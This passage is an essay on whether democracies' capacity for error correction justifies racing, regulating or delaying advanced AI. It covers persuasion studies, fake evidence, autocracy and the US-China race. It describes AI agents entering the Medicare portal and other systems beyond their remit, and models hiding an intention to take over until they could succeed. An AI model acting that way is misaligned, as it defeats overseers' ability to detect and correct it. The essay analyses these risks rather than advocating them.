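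Foresight can fail, though, even in a mature science. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they correctly calculated that it would not. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) reports that the designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954, expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. American physicists could correct their figures before the next test, but if the calculation about the atmosphere had been wrong, no one would have been left to correct it.

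Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied similar reasoning to superintelligence in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They divide AI development into the time before an AI could kill everyone, when developers can run as many experiments as they like, and the time after, when "the artificial superintelligence must never try to kill us, because it would succeed".

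Safety methods therefore have to work in conditions where nobody could test them. An AI in a laboratory has no real opportunity to take over, so its good behaviour there is weak evidence of what it would do if it had one. The comments on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* reproduce a passage from the book's website that compares this with testing a future dictator by making him mock dictator of a small town, where he knows that the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out.

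Yudkowsky argues in a 2026 essay that experience with weaker AI does not remove the problem. NASA had flown earlier probes and understood the physics when it launched Mars Observer, but it lost contact with the craft in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was fuel vapour that had built up in the pipes during 11 months of weightlessness, which no test on Earth could fully reproduce. NASA's experience got the probe most of the way, but it had only one chance with that craft.

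This shows that many small trials can still leave one large untested step, but not that the step is likely to fail. A commenter on the same review points out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Lawfare's article on the book lists three questions it leaves open: how hard it is to align an AI's goals with people's intentions, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman one.

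### Resilience instead of foresight

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which tries to prevent dangers before they do harm, with resilience, the ability to cope with dangers once they appear. People can imagine far more dangers than will ever occur, and the resources they spend on the wrong ones leave them less able to handle a surprise. Wildavsky also objected to "trial without error", the demand that nobody try a new technology until someone has shown that it is safe, because existing hazards that the technology might have reduced go on killing people in the meantime.

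Wildavsky accepted anticipation, or preventing harm in advance, for dangers that people can predict well and know how to prevent. Most dangers of advanced AI meet neither condition, so he would advise relying on resilience, or recovering from harm after it happens. But resilience requires a society that can still respond. Neither strategy works well against a danger that is poorly understood and would leave society unable to respond.

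Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such a danger is unlikely to arise without warning, because organisations give a system important work only after it has done less important work reliably. Suppose a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips. People would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run anything important. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception by AI as an engineering problem, and note that advances in AI also make deception easier to detect. Better cybersecurity and stronger infrastructure would help against both criminals and misaligned AI.

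The incidents of 2026 partly support Narayanan and Kapoor, since the agents' misbehavior did little damage and their developers learned from it. But nobody had decided to trust those agents with the Medicare portal or Hugging Face's systems. The agents got in while working for their own developers, so hospitals' and banks' caution about new products offered no protection. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's view that advanced AI will spread slowly.

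In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan add that restrictions on AI are brittle because openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. When computer worms began causing billions of dollars in damage, the successful response was to reward people for reporting flaws and repair software faster, without limiting who could own a computer. If restrictions gain only a few months, they say, governments should urgently use that time to strengthen schools, hospitals and power grids.

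This argument is persuasive for cyberattacks because defenders usually survive one attack and can prepare for the next. It applies to an AI takeover only if people would also survive the first attempts.

### What is it worth to wait?

Economists have a way to value keeping a choice open. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land when development would be permanent and people might later learn more about what the land was worth. Preserving the land has an extra "option value", even for a decision-maker who does not mind risk, because it can still be developed later.

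Suppose a government is deciding whether to let an AI system run the power grid. The system has a 95% chance of working, which would bring a gain of 100. A year of testing would cost 10, including the lost benefits, and would reveal whether the system is faulty. If it is, the government will not use it. Suppose first that a failure would cost 50, after which engineers could remove the system and restore the grid:

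Deploy now: 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 50 = 92.5

Wait: 0.95 × 100 − 10 = 85

Deploying now is better because testing first gives up more value than it saves by removing the risk. But if a failure would do permanent harm worth 1,000, deploying now is worth only 45 (0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000), while waiting is still worth 85.

Real tests miss things. If a year of testing exposes a fatal fault only with probability q, the government may still deploy a faulty system:

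Wait: 0.95 × 100 − 10 − 0.05 × (1 − q) × 1,000 = 35 + 50q

This is more than 45 only when q is above 0.2. In general, if the tests never condemn a safe system, waiting pays when:

p × q × L > c

Here p is the chance of a fault, L is the harm it would do and c is the loss from waiting. At q = 0.1, people learn very little during the delay, so waiting is worth only 40 and the government would do better to deploy at once.

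The government could also decide never to deploy the system, which is worth 0. That seems a poor choice with the current numbers. If the permanent harm were 10,000, however, deploying at once would be worth −405, and waiting would be worth more than 0 only if q were above 0.83. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence is a case like this, in which the harm would be enormous and the tests poor, so they want companies to stop building towards it.

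Someone who treated extinction as infinitely bad could use the same formula to justify delaying anything that carried the slightest risk. The sociologist Steve Fuller (2016), writing for the technology think tank IEET, compares arguments about existential risk with Pascal's wager, in which the threat of eternal damnation makes belief in God seem prudent however unlikely it is that God exists. If the harm is instead set at 1,000 and the test is perfect, waiting is the better choice only if the chance of a fault is above 1%, so people still need evidence about that chance.

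Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. But when research can answer a question, waiting is valuable. A better objection to waiting would be that astronomers could easily measure the asteroid with seven years to spare, while holding back a useful AI system may give up large benefits and may not settle anything.

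### Finding the fault beforehand

Condoleezza Rice expects congressional hearings and investigative reporting to follow a mistake, but they would come too late to correct a permanent one. Free inquiry can still help by raising q before the decision. In the example, raising q from 0.2 to 0.8 increases the value of waiting from 45 to 75.

Outside testers may try things the developer never considered, and if the law protects her job, an engineer who opposes a launch can explain why. In an autocracy, her director may hide her report, so people might learn little even from a long delay before launch. A democracy has the same problem if only the developer's staff can see the test results.

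Publishing a model's weights lets more people test it but cannot be undone. A developer can avoid this by letting selected evaluators work with the weights on its secure computers, though that excludes most of the critics who might have found a fault.

### When do small failures warn of large ones?

A small failure is most useful when people can find its cause and the same cause could produce a large failure. In 1967 a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 during a rehearsal on the launch pad. NASA identified the probable cause as a damaged wire near a leaking coolant pipe, in a cabin filled with pure oxygen. Six of its seven later attempts to land astronauts on the Moon succeeded. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that AI developers cannot trace failures to their causes in this way. They say that when a model misbehaves, the developer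 retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it. Even a well-understood fault can cause a later accident if warnings are ignored, as they were before Three Mile Island.

The dangerous tendency must also become visible while the AI is still weak. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* expects this to happen because each model is only somewhat more capable than the last, so accidents should become visible long before they become catastrophic. Its author adds in the comments that a disaster without warning would require models to hide their intentions perfectly while still failing at other tasks. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, similarly argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that developers can improve safeguards step by step along with their models. Yudkowsky replies that lending someone ten dollars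 doesn't test whether they can be trusted with a billion, because a clever thief would wait for the larger sum.

The two sides may be right about different faults. A reckless agent, like the Claude models that discounted signs that they had entered real systems, is easy to detect early because it is not trying to hide. An AI that was waiting for its chance would be detected only if it acted too soon or hid its intention poorly. Early models would probably make such mistakes, so some warning is likely. But developers would then train the visible attempts away, and if incidents fell, they might not be able to tell whether they had removed the intention or only the mistakes that exposed it.

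People also have to respond to warning signs. In August 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares described humanity's reaction to the existing ones as "a collective shrug". That has been less true since the break-ins of 2026, though Congress has not passed a law in response.

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026) lists conditions a disaster must meet to prompt effective action. Among other things, it must happen suddenly, people must blame AI for it, and someone must have a workable policy ready. A pandemic that terrorists created with AI's help would be sudden, but investigators might never prove that AI was involved. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19.

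Cyberattacks are easier to trace to AI, but the public may get used to them. Public alarm is a poor guide to how serious an attack was. In 2015, hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack got little attention outside the security community. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, did not reach the pipeline's controls, but it led to fuel shortages, panic buying and White House involvement.

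*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* favours an immediate halt to frontier development, so it counts a response to an AI disaster as successful only if the response restrains AI. By Wildavsky's standard, however, a country that began screening orders for synthetic DNA after an AI-assisted pandemic would have learned from its mistake. But this screening would do little to stop a superintelligence that had deceived its developers, so a sensible response to one AI disaster can leave a country hardly any safer from the next.

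### Can a democracy vote away its power to change course?

Defenders of democracy can reply that democracies are the most likely to keep their options open. A party that expects to lose an election someday has a reason to protect the courts and newspapers it will need in opposition. This is a good argument about seizures of power, and it also helps with dependence on AI, since a new government can pay to rebuild lost skills. It helps much less with published model weights, because copies will still exist after voters remove a reckless government.

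Voters and legislators can also give away the power of correction. In March 1933 the German parliament voted by 444 to 94 to let Hitler's government make laws without it. The vote was not free, because Communist deputies were in custody or in hiding and stormtroopers were in the building, but enough deputies from other parties supported the law to pass it. A vote on AI might look much less ominous. After a serious attack, a parliament might give the government a permanent AI system for monitoring everyone's messages. If a later parliament wanted to end the monitoring, its members would have to organise against a government that could read their messages.

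Constitutions can make it harder to end democracy. Germany's current constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish its basic democratic principles, which fits Popper's demand for safeguards around the institutions that remove rulers. These rules work only if judges, soldiers and officials are willing to enforce them.

Precautions against one permanent mistake can make another more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that containing a superintelligence would require central control over AI, which concentrates power. Spreading AI widely would avoid this, they say, but could release a system nobody can control. Bostrom considered whether sufficiently dangerous technologies might require much stricter political control of the whole world. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* defends political liberty against this idea. A world government able to suppress dangerous research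 could also suppress its critics, and no free country would remain outside it to criticize its mistakes.

People usually accept losing a vote partly because they may win the next one. A permanent decision takes that chance away and also binds people who had no vote. The United States was a democracy when it carried out the Castle Bravo nuclear test, but the fallout landed on Marshall Islanders, who lived under American administration without a vote in American elections, and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

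A narrow majority in one country is a weak basis for a permanent decision about AI. Sweden's parliament must approve a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. A similar rule for permanent AI decisions would give critics an election campaign to look for faults, but legislators would first have to recognise which decisions were permanent.

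## Does AI weaken the press and public debate that correction needs?

An election campaign gives critics time to point out faults in a decision about AI, but voters have to hear the criticism and judge whether it is true. AI could make both harder. It might draw readers away from the newspapers that investigate failures, or fill public debate with fake evidence and fake citizens. It might also talk people out of sound opinions, or leave them dependent on a few companies' models for facts. Researchers have measured some of these effects, but others are still forecasts.

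### Fewer readers for the news

News organisations earn money when people visit their sites. An AI summary at the top of search results can answer a question using reporting that a newspaper paid for, so fewer people click through. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to Google results pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. The study was observational, and Google may show summaries more often for simple questions, which lead to fewer clicks anyway.

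The Reuters Institute at Oxford reported in January 2026 that Google searches sent a third fewer readers to more than 2,500 news sites in November 2025 than a year earlier. AI summaries probably contributed, but interest in the news was also unusually high in November 2024 because of the US presidential election. Publishers, who have good reason to worry, told the institute that they expected to lose more than 40% of their search traffic over the following three years.

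American newspapers cut 57% of their newsroom jobs between 2008 and 2020, before AI summaries were common, mostly because advertising had moved online. Research on earlier closures suggests that after a local newspaper closed, local governments paid 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points more interest on their debts, apparently because lenders trusted them less when no reporter was watching. An AI summary can't replace that reporter. Computer Weekly had to find seven subpostmasters and listen to them before anyone could summarise their stories.

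### Fake evidence and false denials

AI can fabricate a scandal and also makes a real one easier to deny. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), from China's state news agency, describes an AI-generated advertisement in which a Democratic Senate candidate laughed at cards reading "Death to America". Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose that they used AI.

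The political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno told more than 15,000 American adults about real political scandals, then showed some of them the politician involved dismissing the story as misinformation. The false denial won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had watched a video of it. The experiments ran between 2020 and 2022, before convincing AI video was common, so video may now be easier to deny too.

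This is a particular problem for AI incidents, because the evidence is usually a text record of what an agent did, and anyone can forge text. If an engineer leaked such a record anonymously, the company could plausibly call it a fake. A regulator with the power to demand the original could settle whether it was real. Companies could also sign records digitally as their systems create them, which would reveal later changes but not missing records.

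### Counterfeit public opinion

Elected governments learn about mistakes partly from letters and polls. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 30,000 letters to about 7,000 American state legislators. Students wrote some of the letters, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the rest. Legislators answered about 15% of the AI's letters and 17% of the students'.

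Polls are vulnerable as well. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports that AI can evade detection in public surveys. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College built an AI respondent in 2025 that passed 99.8% of the checks meant to catch inattentive people and bots. A small number of fakes can change the result of a close poll. Suppose 48% of the public support a new AI rule, but 5% of the respondents are bots that all say yes:

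0.95 × 48 + 0.05 × 100 = 50.6

The poll then shows a majority that does not exist. A legislator who relies on it misjudges public opinion, much as a dictator misjudges his support from cheering crowds, though the legislator's problem is milder.

People can also use fake accounts to try to change real opinions. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reports that the accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of users for persuasiveness. Some used lies to persuade, including one that posed as a rape victim.

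People on that forum have asked to hear opposing arguments, which is unusual. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a less favourable setting for persuasion. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell its AI chips to China. Tadepalli doubts that the accounts persuaded anyone, but nobody has measured whether they did.

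### How persuasive are chatbots?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI can change minds. In four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a topic unrelated to politics.

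The human persuaders had strong incentives. The debaters included four world champions, chose the issues themselves, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the shift each group achieved compared with the control group.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
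| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI seems to have won by writing more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims it made in each conversation from about 37 to 12.

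Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and listeners could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. That is a serious problem for John Stuart Mill's view that people correct their errors through discussion, because discussion can spread errors just as well if listeners can't tell good evidence from bad. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study with more than 42,000 British participants, found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. It also found that 36% to 42% of one model's effect remained after a month.

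When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. In the fourth experiment, the AI persuaded people to give 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than the control group did, while professional fundraisers persuaded them to give 7 pence more. That effect had also disappeared about four and a half months later.

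People in these experiments had agreed to take part in a conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that secretly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

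Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a political argument. The covert chatbot could also act only when the subject came up, so it might have had more effect on people who often discuss politics. A company with hundreds of millions of users might still value a 1-point shift in a close contest over AI regulation, though outside testers might notice the slant if they compared its model's answers with those of other models.

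People can also recover from bad persuasion. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, but a later correction reversed the increase. Instructing the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies.

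Some warnings also help. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) finds that a chatbot persuades people less if they know beforehand that it is trying to. However, telling people that an AI wrote a message has not made it less persuasive, according to research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns and their allies spent at least $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 American midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 elections. Groups affiliated with the Republicans, who then lost heavily, were behind 90% of the ads (Deck 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the candidates opponents deepfaked most often, won his Senate race in Texas (Javaid 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably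 not going anywhere*).

Tadepalli points out that polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points, whereas effective Republican advertising should have led polls to overestimate them. This is only weak evidence that the advertisements failed, because polls go wrong for many reasons and Republicans might have lost by more without them. But the polling error does make a large effect unlikely.

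A few campaigns tried chatbots that held text conversations with voters, which is much closer to what the experiments tested. In one campaign, 1.7% of the voters contacted replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied, or about two or three of every thousand voters contacted, stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

Attention is therefore a tighter limit than persuasive skill. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including what a campaign pays to reach people, against $100 by traditional methods. That saving is too small to transform politics. Before the midterms, the Stanford sociologist Robb Willer thought AI agents might flood social media to divide Americans further (Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*). There were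 many automated accounts in 2026, but there is little sign so far that they changed many votes.

### Relying on a few models for facts

*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. But in a survey of voters reported by Xinhua, about 40% had received election details from an AI summary in their search results. So most people who get political facts from AI may be reading answers they didn't specifically request.

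AI answers are fairly reliable on simple matters. Bode and Groome report that answers about when, where and how to vote were mostly 92% to 95% accurate, though less so in Spanish. AI is less reliable on news. In 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 AI answers to questions about the news and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them, most often with sourcing. Users may not notice these problems. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) describes an experiment in which people became less sceptical of a chatbot the more conversational it was, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong".

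A shared source of facts also makes errors harder to catch. Suppose three newsrooms each have a 20% chance of missing a false claim by an AI company. If they check it independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8% (0.2³). If they all rely on the same model, and it also has a 20% chance of missing the claim, the chance that all three miss it is 20%. Even a model more accurate than any one newsroom could leave the public worse informed than three independent newsrooms would.

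Political slant is a more familiar worry, but there is less evidence that it has much effect in normal use. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models shifted opinion when researchers told them to argue for one side, but their ordinary informational answers had no measurable effect. A company could secretly give its model such instructions, for instance to play down the company's accidents.

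### AI that helps critics

AI can also make critics more effective. Two Chicago newsrooms, City Bureau and the Invisible Institute, won a Pulitzer Prize in 2024 for showing how badly the police had handled missing-person cases, many involving Black women and girls. They trained a model to search thousands of police misconduct records for complaints that officials had filed under other headings. A small newsroom could use similar tools on an AI company's records, but only if a court or legislature made the company hand them over.

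Automated fact-checking has a more mixed record. In an experiment published in 2024, ChatGPT correctly identified most false headlines, but seeing its verdicts did not, on average, make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. When it wrongly called a true headline false, people believed the headline less. Longer conversations have done better. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which three rounds of discussion with a model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by up to 20%, with effects that could last two months.

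AI may also help groups find common ground. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published tests of the "Habermas Machine", named after Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The system drafts several statements that the group might accept, predicts how each member would rank them, and presents the likely winner. Members criticise that statement, and the system revises it.

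More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the study. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. But the system did not check facts, so a group could agree on something false.

Summerfield and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a model suggested politer wording to Americans arguing about gun control. The participants accepted about two-thirds of its suggestions, and the conversations improved. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of the Bowling Green area in Kentucky used an online platform to propose and vote on ideas for its future, and AI tools summarised the results. This showed that the method can work on the scale of a town, though a summary can still leave out a correct but unpopular warning.

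*Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook with many more proposals of this kind, including tools that track which arguments a community has left unresolved. Such tools would suit error correction better than ones that only look for agreement. But so far there is much more evidence that AI can improve a discussion than that it leads a government to reverse a mistake.

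### What AI does to autocracies

Harm to democratic debate matters less to the error-correction argument if AI does similar harm to autocrats' sources of information.

AI helps autocrats watch people. The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied Chinese local governments' purchases of facial-recognition technology and found that officials bought more of it after local unrest. Where they had already bought more, weather that usually brings out protesters led to fewer protests than elsewhere. Preventing protests removes a threat to the government but also a source of information, since rulers can learn from protests that a policy such as zero-COVID is failing.

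The political scientist Ian Bremmer argues that AI may stabilize closed political systems for this reason, while destabilizing open ones. The Chinese evidence is consistent with his claim about closed systems. But a ruler can be both secure and badly informed, so stability alone does not count against the error-correction argument.

Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022 that AI could feed dictators' false beliefs. A ruler who distrusts his officials may turn to an AI system because it has no career to protect. But the system learns from what frightened citizens write and officials choose to record, so it can repeat the same distortions while seeming objective. If the ruler then bases policy on its answers, people adapt to the policy and their behaviour seems to confirm it. Nobody has yet documented a major mistake caused this way. Still, Chinese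 models already give less accurate answers about Chinese politics than foreign models do, and an official who consults one may not realise this.

Censorship can make AI less useful to censors. The political scientist Eddie Yang points out that a model needs examples of criticism to learn to recognise it, and that repression makes these examples scarce because people stop writing them. More computing power does not solve this, because no model can tell loyal citizens from disloyal ones by their posts if they all post the same praise. Data from freer countries can help, so an autocracy may partly depend on open debate elsewhere to control debate at home.

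AI could still solve one of the autocrat's information problems. Officials in one Chinese prefecture kept corruption complaints from their superiors, but most of those complaints stayed on public websites. A national government could now have an AI system read every such complaint directly, which would help it catch corrupt local officials. This would help much less with the leader's own mistakes, because people are more afraid to write about those and the leader may not want to hear about them.

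### How much of the decline is AI's fault?

The United States develops the most capable AI models, and its press has been losing freedom. Reporters Without Borders ranked it 57th out of 180 countries for press freedom in 2025, down from 45th two years earlier. V-Dem's scores for 2025 also show a decline. Other democracies with significant AI industries varied widely in the 2025 press-freedom ranking, with Britain 20th, Canada 21st, France 25th, South Korea 61st and Japan 66th. China was 178th, so the American press remains far freer than the Chinese press.

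AI explains little of the decline of the American press. In February 2025 the White House began excluding Associated Press reporters from events because the agency would not adopt President Trump's new name for the Gulf of Mexico. That July, Congress withdrew $1.1 billion from public broadcasting. Neither decision had anything to do with AI, and the loss of newspaper jobs began well before chatbots existed.

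But these pressures can reinforce each other. If AI summaries take more of a newspaper's income, the newspaper will have less money to defend itself in court when a president or an AI company sues it.

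## Does the argument support racing, regulation or delay?

Condoleezza Rice told Stanford Engineering's podcast that she belonged in the "run hard and run fast category", because she wanted AI's mistakes to happen where hearings and reporters would expose them. Others accept that democracies correct mistakes better but want binding rules, or a ban on the most advanced systems. They disagree with her mainly about what error correction requires and how a race affects it.

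### The case for going first

Whoever builds the most capable systems will usually be the first to encounter their faults. Suppose AI agents start to deceive their testers only above a certain level of capability. If an American company reaches that level first, its staff may talk, reporters may publish the story, and a Chinese company that gets there a year later can look for the same fault. If the Chinese company gets there first, its director may suppress the finding, leaving the Americans to discover the fault themselves. The order matters most for faults that nobody foresaw, since developers anywhere can test for known ones.

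This is a good reason to prefer that democracies lead in AI. To justify light regulation as well, Rice needs two more claims: that stricter rules would make America lose its lead, and that exposing mistakes afterward would achieve most of what the rules would have. The first is hard to judge without knowing which rules she has in mind. The AI incidents of 2026 count against the second, because the public heard about most of them only when a company chose to disclose them.

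### Altman, Aschenbrenner and Amodei

Three well-known advocates of a democratic lead rely on error correction much less than Rice does. In *Who will control the future of AI?*, a Washington Post article of July 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that a US-led coalition should stay ahead because authoritarian governments would keep AI's benefits to themselves, spy on their citizens and build new cyberweapons. He credited America's lead to a political system that lets companies and academics "research, innovate and build". He was claiming that freedom produces discoveries, which could be true even if freedom did nothing to expose mistakes.

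Altman also wanted dialogue with China and suggested an international body for AI, perhaps modelled on the IAEA. By February 2026 he was warning against concentrating advanced AI in a single company or nation, according to Business Today's *AI for all* (2026).

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, relies explicitly on error correction in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He writes that he believes in democracy because "I don't know what the right values are", and so he puts his faith in "mechanisms of error correction, experimentation, competition, and adaption". He fears that a dictator with superintelligence could use obedient robot police and near-perfect lie detectors to make his rule permanent, so that nobody could ever revise the regime's values.

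Aschenbrenner uses error correction to explain why an autocrat's victory would be so bad. It plays a much smaller part in his plan for avoiding technical accidents, which relies on extra time and government control. He expects the leading companies to merge into a national project by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred core researchers at a secure location. He argues that courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders are a better check on power than a company's board.

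Aschenbrenner may be right about boards, but reporters and independent scientists could hardly look for faults in a secret government AI project. He notes that even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm the AI project's key officials. But senators would not learn what the project's tests had found by confirming its director.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, bases his case for a democratic lead mainly on military power and the danger of repression. In June 2026 he wrote that a country three years behind in AI might resemble medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He wants democracies to share advanced chips with each other and deny them to adversaries. In November he rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

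He relies on error correction when discussing domestic oversight. He had supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety tests and incidents, hoping legislators would learn from the evidence what to regulate. He also describes public concern about AI's risks as "democratic accountability working as it should". Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* adds another reason for a lead, that democracies could then shape the rules and norms for AI.

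Most of these reasons would still hold if autocracies were just as good at finding technical faults, so they need separate evidence. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) finds that evidence lacking. He accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination when factories, energy and engineers matter too.

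### What a lead does not prevent

Even if America makes the first mistakes, China can still make and hide its own. Suppose each country has a 20% chance of a serious accident when its developers reach a new level of capability. If the Americans arrive first and have an accident, their published findings cut China's chance to 10%. If they have no accident, there is no failure to learn from, and China's chance stays at 20%. The chance of a hidden Chinese accident is then:

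0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 18%

The American lead has lowered it by only two percentage points. If racing also makes both countries careless, so that each starts with a 25% chance, and an American accident still halves China's, the result is:

0.25 × 0.125 + 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 22%

That is worse than the original 20%. The figures are invented, and they leave out safety methods that American companies could publish without having an accident first. Sharing those methods might help far more if Chinese developers used them, though they might not. Soviet nuclear officials had the findings from Three Mile Island and ignored them.

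Hidden accidents matter to other countries because their effects can cross borders. Radioactive dust from Chernobyl reached Sweden, and an American company's AI agent has already entered an Australian government system. If a Chinese AI agent escaped from a test and got into an American hospital's computers, the hospital might never learn where it came from.

Racing also gives the leading country reasons to hide its faults, as Macmillan had after the Windscale fire. An American official might fear that news of a dangerous fault would help China exploit it, or lead Congress to slow American companies down. Just Security's *Is AI the Right Sword for Democracy?* says that governments and companies already seem reluctant to tell the public how they use AI in war. It argues that democracy is slow by design, so a government that drops careful testing and public consent to keep up with an autocracy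 damages the democracy it is trying to defend.

*Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply from July 2024, argues that treating AI as a matter of national security makes a dangerous race more likely. It draws on the scholar Nathan Sears, who thought that countries failed to remove earlier threats to humanity because they put national security first. This is partly right, but American essays can't be the only cause of the race, because China had already set its goal of AI leadership in 2017.

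People who favour racing could reply that a country can keep its methods secret and still publish its failures. OpenAI could describe how its agent got into the Medicare portal without revealing how it trained the agent. That works for many incidents, but evidence of danger is sometimes also useful to competitors, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence.

### Can a lead buy time for caution?

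Aschenbrenner answers worries about haste by arguing that a country with a comfortable lead can "cash in" part of it. The country could pause for six months at a critical point, or move much of its computing power from improving AI to making it safe. A six-month pause would use up a quarter of a two-year lead but would be longer than a two-month lead, which he says would leave "no margin at all for safety".

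If the best Chinese models are about four months behind, as Mozilla's estimate suggests, a six-month pause would use up the whole lead. Trying to build a larger lead also has a drawback. Amodei acknowledges that a company at the front speeds up the whole field, although it can also pull others towards safer practices.

No person or company acting alone can use America's lead over China to slow down. A company that stops for six months will lose customers to American competitors long before a Chinese one overtakes it. This is why Amodei, in the plan he published in September, asks companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. He says some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

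Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. Amodei may be sincere and still be wrong about how much caution is enough, and voters have no way to dismiss him if he is wrong.

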